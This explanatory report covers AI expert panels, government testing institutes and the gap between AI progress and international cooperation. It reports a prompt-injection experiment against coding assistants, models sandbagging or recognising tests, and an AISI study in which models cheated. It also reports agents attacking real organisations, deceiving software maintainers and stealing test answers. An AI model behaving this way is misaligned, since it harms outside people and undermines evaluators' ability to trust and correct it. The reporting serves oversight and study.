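# Expert panels on emerging technologies and the gap between AI development and international cooperation

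## What expert panels do and which gap they are meant to close

On 1 July 2026, a group of 40 scientists and other specialists with a United Nations mandate warned the world's governments that artificial intelligence (AI) was advancing faster than anyone could measure or govern it. The group, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), or UN Panel, gave the warning in its first report, only four months after its members first met. The United Nations (2026) said in announcing the report that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with what AI can do. Five days later, government delegates gathered in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance, with the report as their common starting point.

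The UN Panel is an expert panel, a group of specialists whom governments appoint to assess the evidence on a question but who cannot make rules. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does this work for global warming, and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation does it for radiation. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, proposed a panel for AI and cited both as precedents. The gap arises because AI capabilities change within months, while governments take years to agree on rules.

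### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. General-purpose means that the same model can draft a letter, debug a program and explain a contract. A system that only looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina is also AI, but it is not a frontier model. Which models qualify changes over time. OpenAI's GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was one in April 2026. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, defined the frontier by comparison with "today's most advanced models", which keeps the definition current but does not specify which models it covers.

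An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions at doctoral level, tests ability. The best models answered 36% of the questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95% correctly. Testing a safeguard means trying to get round it. In one experiment that the UN Panel cites, attackers hid instructions in documents and code that AI programming assistants would read. Up to 84% of the attempts ended with the assistant running a malicious command.

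A safeguard is a technical or legal measure against harm from AI. Training a model to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack is a technical safeguard. The European Union's requirement that companies report serious incidents with high-risk systems is a legal one. Technical safeguards can be undone. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with the skill can retrain it to weaken or remove its refusals.

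A scientific assessment is a structured review of existing research that sets out what researchers know, what they dispute and what they do not know. For example, the UN Panel reports that employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel suggests that national institutions may account for the difference, and lists labour-market effects among the questions on which it cannot yet reach a confident conclusion.

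The governance gap is the lag between what AI can do and what governments understand, regulate and agree on with each other. The UN Panel's history gives a rough measure of it. On 22 September 2024, governments committed to creating the panel, and they received its first findings 21 months later. According to an estimate in the Panel's report, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months over the same years. That makes between three and just over five doublings in 21 months, so leading systems could handle such tasks between 8 and 38 times as long when the findings arrived as when governments made the commitment.

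### A research gap, an information gap and an agreement gap

The governance gap has three parts, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for the others.

The research gap is the gap between what AI systems can do and what scientists understand about them. When every leading model scores close to 100% on a test, the test can no longer show which model is more capable. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour during the test less reliable evidence of how they behave elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem an "evaluation gap". BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* explains that test results are an unreliable guide to performance in real use, partly because the answers have leaked into training data and partly because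 the tests cover too few kinds of task.

The information gap is the difference between what scientists know and what officials know. A finding can remain in the technical literature for a year without reaching anyone who drafts laws. According to the UN Panel, most governments, even in rich countries, lack the technical staff to follow the field. They also face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, a choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late to act.

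The agreement gap lies between national positions and joint action. Two governments can accept every number in the same report and still refuse to restrain their own companies, because each suspects that the other will not restrain its own. Many governments are also absent from international initiatives. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) were party to all of them and 118 were party to none. The advisory body identified international gaps in representation, coordination and implementation. All three mainly concern how states deal with one another, so they belong to the agreement gap, and better science alone would not close them.

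Of these, a panel can directly address only the information gap. It can give every government the same readable account of the evidence on the same day, as the UN Panel did. Even this has practical limits. In the days before Geneva, the download page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French.

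A panel can do little to close the research gap. Under its mandate, the UN Panel reviews existing research and does not run experiments, so where nobody has done the study, it can only report that the evidence is missing. It identifies seven such gaps, including how great the risk is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. Some of the language around the launch obscured this limit. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told reporters, in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026), that "we can no longer say we did not know". Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, called the findings "independently verified". That description is too strong for what is known about frontier models. The Panel itself writes that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models and that government experts mostly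 see the test data developers choose to share.

A panel can narrow the agreement gap only indirectly, if at all. The advisory body expected a UN panel to correct misperceptions between countries and build trust. That may turn out to be right, but it was a forecast made when no such panel for AI existed, and rival states may accept the same facts without changing what they are willing to do.

### Four kinds of body

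The bodies in this field have different jobs, although newspapers tend to call them all "AI panels" or "AI watchdogs". If the question were whether a new model could help an amateur attack a power grid, a testing institute would test the model. An expert panel would compare the institute's result with other studies and judge how certain the answer is. An advisory board might propose that developers withhold such models. Government delegates would then decide whether their countries would require this.

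The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment of general-purpose AI led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, both summarise research. The UN General Assembly asked the UN Panel for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) notes. Avoiding prescription is difficult in practice, and the UN Panel wrote in its first report that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, which is hard to read as anything but advice to legislators.

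AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, whatever their official name. The British government presented the first one in November 2023, and companies at the Bletchley summit agreed to let it test their models before release. Expert panels depend on the evidence these institutes produce, because without independent test results they have to rely more heavily on what the companies publish.

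Advisory boards recommend policy. One example is the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which had 39 members and a 12-month term. It ended its work with seven proposals, including a global fund and an AI office in the UN Secretariat. Guterres told the UN Panel at its first meeting that the advisory body's work had been policy-oriented, while the Panel's was to be scientific (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

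States can make commitments at meetings of government delegates, although they often choose not to. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July 2026, is such a meeting, though companies, researchers and civil society also take part. The UN Panel presents its annual report there. The Panel relates to the Dialogue much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change relates to the yearly UN climate conference, except that the climate conference negotiates under a treaty and the Dialogue has none. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, neither the Panel nor the Dialogue can regulate or enforce anything.

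### From Bletchley to the UN Panel, 2023 to 2026

Two lines of work, one attached to a series of summits and the other to the UN, began within a week of each other.

Guterres convened the advisory body on 26 October 2023 (United Nations, *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*). On 1 and 2 November, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. They also backed a "State of the Science" report chaired by Bengio (UK government, *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). That project became the International AI Safety Report. After an interim version, the full report came out in January 2025 (UK government, *International scientific report on the safety of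 advanced AI*). The second edition came out on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, each nominated an adviser.

The UN process took longer to produce an assessment. The advisory body published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. Three days later, the General Assembly adopted *The Pact for the Future* (2024) without a vote. An annex to the pact, the Global Digital Compact, committed governments to setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue. Governments took another 11 months to settle the terms, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and they first met on 3 March.

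The advisory body had proposed two dialogue meetings a year, quarterly research digests and extra reports whenever new risks emerged. In the resolution, member states agreed to a slower timetable of one dialogue a year, lasting at most two days, and one annual report. They left it to the Panel to decide whether to write shorter briefs in between. The Panel says it will issue such briefs and keep its first report up to date. Its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

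The UN describes the Panel's report as the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI. The International AI Safety Report had already appeared twice, so the claim depends on what "global" means. Every UN member state helped create the Panel, whereas the earlier project grew out of an invitation-only summit. The International AI Safety Report concentrates on the capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI, while the UN Panel also covers opportunities, schools, farming, children's rights and many other non-military subjects. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

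### From evidence to compliance

A panel's work leads to safer AI only if several more steps follow its report. The experiment with the programming assistants illustrates the whole process. Researchers find evidence that hidden instructions can take over the assistants. A panel weighs this evidence against other studies and writes an assessment of how far to trust it. A minister's staff read the assessment and believe it. The minister then needs an incentive to act, for instance that a common security standard would protect the country's own power companies. If enough governments have that incentive, they may agree on the standard. Each government then has to make its own companies comply, and the others need some way of checking that it has done so.

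There are five steps from evidence to compliance, and a failure at any one stops the process. If each step independently had an 80% chance of success, all five would succeed about a third of the time. The 80% figure is invented, but the calculation shows how an excellent report can change nothing, and why improving it further may be a poor use of effort.

Governments sometimes take these steps in a different order. At Bletchley, they declared on 1 November 2023 that frontier AI could do catastrophic harm, and agreed the next day to support a scientific report on the evidence.

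## Why governments do not share an understanding of advanced AI

Most governments do not see the evidence on the most capable models, so the process often fails at its first step. In April 2026, Anthropic gave 12 named and 30 anonymous organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mozilla used it to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships*. In May, Claudia Plattner, head of the German cybersecurity agency BSI, told lawmakers that EU and national authorities had still not tested the model. The BSI had to rely on its British and American counterparts, according to Antena 3's *China ar putea dezvolta în secret propriul "Mythos"*, which cites Politico.

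### Companies hold the evidence

According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, private companies developed 91% of the notable AI models of 2025. Institutions based in the United States produced 59 of them, those in China 35, and those elsewhere 13. Even if each of those 13 came from a different country, 178 of the UN's 193 member states had no developer of a notable model that year.

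The result is an information asymmetry, in which one side knows something that the other needs but cannot check. Suppose a company runs 20 safety tests on a new model. The model passes 16, and the company sends the government only those 16 results. All of them are accurate, but the official who reads them will think the model is safer than it is. Knowing that companies may select their results does not help the official much, because the official cannot tell whether any are missing.

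Unlike drug makers and aircraft manufacturers, AI developers do not have to satisfy independent assessors, so the UN Panel concludes that assurance of safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. Some developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but they set the threshold themselves and no outsider verifies it. Developers also have good reason to withhold details of a flaw, since these can help an attacker, but outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal to share is motivated by security or embarrassment.

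A government that obtains the evidence may keep it from other governments. On 2 June 2026, President Trump issued an order asking developers to voluntarily give US officials access to certain models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. A classified test of hacking ability determines which models the order covers. By mid-October the administration had not published its framework for AI models, and according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for code-breaking and communications security, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several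 models, and other governments would presumably like to know which ones and why.

Foreign access can also end suddenly. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all non-Americans, including its own foreign staff, access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, as Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* reports. Any foreign agency testing them would have had to stop.

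Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone with suitable hardware can examine them without permission. That source of evidence may be shrinking. Plattner told the lawmakers that several Chinese companies had recently stopped updating their open models, possibly a sign that they were moving to develop models in private.

### Tests mislead in different directions

Even if companies handed over all their results, governments would still have trouble interpreting them, because memorisation inflates scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test without having seen them, but a quarter of the questions and their answers were in its training data. It answers that quarter correctly from memory and solves 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. An official who sees only the 70% cannot calculate the 60% without knowing what share of the test was in the training data,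 and the developer may not know either.

Easy tests do not distinguish well between models. On a test with 200 questions, scores of 95% and 96% differ by two questions, which could be due to luck or a mistake in the answer key. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but scores on these rise quickly too. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be difficult for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A body that reports once a year could easily miss most of the period in which such a test is informative.

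A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on questions about dangerous abilities, with or without being instructed to, and its score would then understate the danger. Memorisation has the opposite effect, making a model seem more capable than it is, so officials cannot correct every score by the same amount. They would need to know which problem affected which test.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are even harder to assess. An agent asked to repair a program may take hundreds of steps, use other software and change the system it is working on, so evaluators cannot simply check its work against an answer key, as they can with a quiz. The UN Panel considers the methods for judging such behaviour underdeveloped, especially where several agents interact and may collude or interfere with each other.

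The available remedies tend to increase dependence on whoever holds the evidence. Researchers keep test questions private so that models cannot memorise them, but a government without access to the questions then has to trust those who have it. Another method is to train a separate program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can do this for a closed model only if the developer gives them access. Realistic test environments for agents cost more to build than question-and-answer tests, and few organisations have invested enough to build them. Monitoring a model after release avoids some of these difficulties because it records real use, but any harm it detects will already have occurred.

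### Few states have the staff or the computers

In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, the groups of linked processors used to train and run models. China had 15%, and all other countries together had 10%. These figures cover both public and private clusters by location, so they do not measure how much computing power each government can use. But a state with hardly any clusters on its territory will struggle to test large models at home. It can buy more computing power, but several steps in the supply chain each depend on one dominant supplier: ASML for the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC for making the chips and NVIDIA for designing them.

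AI specialists are scarce too. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reports that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. The UN advisory body gives the same figure, and the two may well rest on the same count. Absence and lack of expertise probably reinforce each other, because a government that takes no part in the talks has less reason to hire specialists, and without them it has little to contribute if it joins.

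A state can use another country's test results, but they may not apply at home. Models are more likely to give unsafe answers in languages with little digital text than in English, so a model that passes a test in English may fail in the language its users speak. A test written in London or San Francisco would probably not cover the UN Panel's example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money platforms in local languages.

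Money alone does not solve the problem. Germany has a well-established cybersecurity agency and could surely have paid for the computers to run a test of Mythos in May, but it did not have access to the model. If a poorer state gained access tomorrow, it would still need people able to design a test and computers to run it on.

### Experts disagree about facts and about values

Governments that consult outside experts may get conflicting answers. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Of those surveyed, 78% agreed or strongly agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks". The experts clustered around two views, one of AI as a tool that people can control and the other of AI as an agent that they cannot. Only 21% had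 heard of instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

The sceptics may be unfamiliar with the vocabulary of AI risk because they already thought the risk far-fetched and had little reason to study it, so more reading might not change their minds. The sample is small, and the statement is mild enough that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could agree with it. Still, the survey suggests that a minister who consults two qualified experts could hear two incompatible descriptions of what AI is before either expert discusses policy.

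Some of these disputes are about facts and some are about values. A rough test is whether any measurement could settle the dispute. The dispute behind the American order of 12 June involved both. Amazon had reportedly told the administration that it could bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, a restricted version of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the techniques had identified only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that rival models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a software vulnerability specialist who reviewed Amazon's paper, argued that the techniques mainly helped defenders and that blocking them would make the model less useful for defence.

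Testers with access to rival models could check whether those models find the same flaws. But people who agree on every test result could still disagree about how much extra help for attackers is acceptable in return for a given amount of help for defenders, because that is a value judgment. A panel may narrow a factual dispute, but it has no special authority over the trade-off. The UN Panel's members did not have to agree on every point even in their own report.

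### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make decisions while much of this is unsettled. They may act too early and impose rules against a danger that turns out to be minor or nonexistent, or act too late and suffer a harm they could have prevented. Precautions against one error make the other more likely. For example, officials who insist on strong evidence will impose fewer needless rules but miss more real dangers.

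A government deciding whether to act now or wait can compare the expected loss from each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *E* the loss from a rule that proves needless and *L* the loss from a danger that the rule would have prevented. Acting now has the lower expected loss when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*E*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *E*/(*E* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *E*, the government should act once it thinks the danger is more than 10% likely, even if it has no proof and thinks the danger is probably not real.

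If a good study will appear in three months and nothing bad can happen before then, a government should wait for it. Choosing between acting now and waiting for better evidence is hard because AI often changes faster than research on it. If a study takes 18 months and developers release a new generation of models every six, the study will describe models three generations old. Waiting can also close off options, because nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

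An obvious objection is that this reasoning can justify any rule. If *L* is large enough, the required probability falls almost to zero, so anyone who imagines a terrible enough catastrophe can demand a ban on nearly anything. A developer can use the same reasoning to demand that governments leave the industry alone, by saying that a rule would delay the cure for a major disease and treating that delay as the catastrophe. Because the reasoning can support both a ban and its opposite, the dilemma does not seem to support any particular measure by itself.

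One reply is that governments can choose reversible measures, such as a rule that lapses after a year unless they renew it. If such a rule does a quarter as much harm when it proves needless, the threshold in the example falls from 10% to just under 3%, which makes it easier to justify acting on weak evidence. This is only a partial answer, because reversibility limits only the harm from believing a false alarm.

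Measures that take effect only after a specified finding answer the objection better, because their supporters have to say in advance what evidence would count. The European Commission's draft Quantum Act, presented on 25 November 2026, includes one. According to Clubic's *Menace de l'IA sur la cryptographie*, it would let the Commission impose binding deadlines for replacing older encryption if advances in code-breaking or delays by member states justified them. Such measures are useful only if the people who can invoke them learn of the finding, and events a week after the draft was presented showed how uncertain that is.

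### Who knew about the cryptographic weaknesses

Cryptography scrambles data so that only the intended recipient can read them, and much of it relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement, published by OpenAI, that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses did not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods, and said only that they had made the discoveries "in recent months".

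The US government heard next. According to VandeHei, the administration and the companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American AI safety institute, that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work. It is unclear whether all of them did, and Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) describes the joint statement as a sign that tests continue.

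Other governments and the public got their first official warning on 2 December. The NSA called the companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. The NSA and two other US bodies also wrote that recent AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports both statements. They are compatible, but a foreign official would have learned little from them about how fast to move. Some private companies knew more. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, wrote that his firm had received a briefing and could not yet give all the details, according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*.

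Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) showed on 3 December that it knew at least something beyond the American announcement. According to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, NCSC chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse told reporters that there was a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms in current use, but gave no specifics. The agency must have examined the discovery, or trusted somebody who had, to call it valid. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which organisations should complete the most urgent replacements by 1 January 2031, and its chief executive, Richard Horne, advised a "measured approach" for most users.

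The European Commission's spokesman said on the same day that Europe shared the American concerns and assessment, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Europe calls to beef up cybersecurity against AI, quantum threats* (2026). But Kurir's *AMERIKANCI DRŽE EVROPSKU UNIJU "U MRAKU"*, citing Politico, reports that EU governments worried Washington was not giving them full information, and that officials had to judge the risk and reassure the public without reliable data. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the University of Leuven, expected the key information to arrive only after a delay. If both accounts are correct, Europe largely adopted an assessment it could not check. The published accounts do not suggest that the remaining states had more than the public statements.

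Those statements were easy to misread. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had announced a separate result, a method that quantum computers could use against some post-quantum cryptography. News reports mentioned the two together, and the companies did not state that the warning and the result were unrelated until 5 December. Before that, a government might reasonably have assumed that the warning was about Anthropic's published result. It might then have doubted whether to adopt post-quantum methods, even though the NSA was urging everyone to adopt them.

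The companies and the US government had a serious reason to keep the work secret. American intelligence officials feared that China could steal it and use it to break encryption, and an account detailed enough for every government to verify might also be useful to an attacker. The UN Panel could not easily have helped, because it publishes its findings and its members include scientists from the United States, China and Russia.

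Governments without the details still had good grounds to act. Replacing encryption can be slow and expensive, but it also protects against future quantum computers, so the effort would not be wasted if the AI discoveries led nowhere. Delay does damage that later rules cannot undo, because spies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it one day. If they intercept a medical record in 2030 that should stay private for 20 years, its encryption has to hold until 2050.

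These governments could not judge how quickly to move. Whitehouse called the British timetable sufficient, while Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the opposition Conservatives, called it too long. The BSI did not rule out much shorter deadlines. The Commission left the EU's deadline for critical infrastructure at the end of 2030, and even with the powers in its draft law, it would have needed evidence held by others. Perhaps the best public clue was that OpenAI and Anthropic, the best-informed parties, brought forward the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. The clue is imperfect because a technology company can replace its systems faster than a country can, and the companies may have hurried partly because they are attractive targets.

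## How government institutes test AI models themselves

Governments can test AI models themselves instead of relying on the word of a company or an ally. Britain does this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of the science ministry. The United States does it through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so both depend on developers' voluntary cooperation. AISI's access also depends on a foreign government, which can ask those developers not to share their models.

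### From agreement to published score

CAISI works through agreements with individual companies, and in May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024 and are based on memoranda of understanding, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards. With the safeguards on, a model may refuse a task it could easily do, and the tester would learn little about its ability.

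AISI gets similar access. When it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it began with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of text. Finding the string proves success, so nobody has to judge the attempt. AISI averaged five runs per model and let each run use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

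Each of these tasks tests a specific skill, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of steps across several machines. AISI therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, and a later version did so in six of ten. The later version also solved a second network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had solved.

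If both versions of Mythos Preview had the same 45% chance of taking over The Last Ones, their numbers of successes in ten attempts each would still differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. But AISI acknowledges that both networks were small and undefended and that the model started inside them, so the scores do not show that it could take over a well-defended bank's network.

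AISI published these scores with the number of attempts and an outline of the tasks, but it does not always publish this much. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported earlier that AISI had evaluated 22 models without naming them and had released detailed results for two. CAISI's announcement in May gave the total number of evaluations but no results. An official in a third country may therefore know that a test took place but not how the model performed. Nobody has to act on AISI's findings, even in Britain.

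### A study of cheating

In July 2026 AISI published a study of whether models keep to the rules of its tests. It gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic capture-the-flag tasks with explicit rules and an intended route to the solution, and looked for runs in which a model had left that route or done something the rules prohibited. All five models cheated, although no instruction encouraged them to, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8%. The true rates may be higher, because AISI used another AI model to look for violations and it may have missed some.

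More capable models were not consistently more likely to cheat. AISI attributes much of the variation in cheating between models to how companies trained them, which suggests that developers can reduce it. Asking the models afterwards was of little use, because they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, if the evaluator counts a stolen answer as a solved task. It can also be dangerous in itself. AISI had accidentally made one of the tasks impossible to solve, and a model working on it tried to get into AISI's testing systems through an outside service. AISI says the attempt might have worked against weaker security.

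### How governments learned of the 2026 incidents

Four days after AISI published that study, one of its tests began to affect people outside the institute. AISI was comparing two simulated networks and ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainers. A maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

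The activity started on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. According to Cyber Daily, it told the public on 4 August. AISI therefore took up to three days to notice the activity, and any government that Britain had not told privately waited another week. AISI detected the activity through its general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the evaluation as it ran.

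The companies also had incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had exploited weaknesses in their test environment and taken test answers from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic said that it had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which its models had entered the systems of real organisations. The Indian Express describes both disclosures. Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments. Because it found the intrusions by reviewing past runs, they had happened some time before anyone counted them as incidents.

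Outsiders learned of all this mainly from the organisations that had run the tests. AISI had more reason to be open than a company preparing to sell a model, because its job is to find such behaviour and publish it. But in September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) reports that on 9 October a new US task force on AI said developers must report security incidents with their models.

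The AISI incident does not show that the public versions of these models behave in the same way, because AISI had removed filters that ordinary users cannot remove. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, also notes that the institute had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI cannot yet say how far the agents believed that they were in a fictional test. But some agents acted this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly, so the badly configured tasks do not fully explain what happened.

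Because of the incident, AISI also paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). In the meantime, it designed a simulation to test for the same kind of behaviour without risk to outsiders. In the simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI had turned the July accident into a repeatable test by late September, which is fast for a public body, but developers had released several new models by then.

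### Why institutes need comparable methods

Ten founding members set up an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on common good practice in evaluation. China is not a founding member, so the network does not connect it with the United States, the other country that produces most of the leading models.

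In one joint exercise, members tested models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and human reviewers sometimes disagreed with the AI models that graded the answers. Another exercise, which AISI announced in July 2025, tried out methods for testing agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. Pairs of institutes also work together. In 2026, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at cyberattacks.

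Outside such exercises, each institute largely chooses its own methods, and OpenAI and Anthropic have complained to AISI that its tests differ from the American ones. The companies would benefit from dealing with only one set of tests, but the complaint is fair. AISI found that letting an agent use more computing power changes both its measured ability and the apparent speed of progress. An institute that stops a model after 50 million tokens might correctly report that it cannot take over a network, while one that allows 100 million might correctly report that it can.

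The problem becomes serious when an agreement depends on the result. Suppose several states promise to restrict any model that takes over a simulated network in more than half of its attempts. If two institutes use identical methods to test a model ten times each, and its real success rate is exactly 50%, they will reach opposite verdicts by chance 47% of the time. If their methods also differed, a government that disliked a verdict could always blame the other side's test. Although chance would still affect the results, common methods allow institutes to pool their attempts and leave less room for bad faith when states check each other's compliance.

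Secrecy makes it harder for institutes in different countries to repeat each other's tests. According to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026), the White House kept even the metrics secret when it completed its voluntary testing framework on 3 August 2026. A foreign institute cannot repeat a test without knowing how success is measured. The usual reasons for keeping a test private do not apply to sharing it with a partner institute trusted to keep the details confidential.

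### Access that Washington can withdraw

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off foreigners' access to the models. The company disabled them for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms the order, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official's confirmation that the Commerce Department sent it. The department used an "is-informed letter", with which it tells a particular company that it needs an export licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

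The order also applied to allies, including cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). AISI and the US government had both helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but this did not prevent the suspension. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later gave eight other models the task behind the government's most serious concern, and that all of them could do it, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7. Anthropic produced these results itself and used them in its defence. American organisations began to get Mythos 5 back on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a new filter and CAISI had tested it, and access to both models returned on 1 July.

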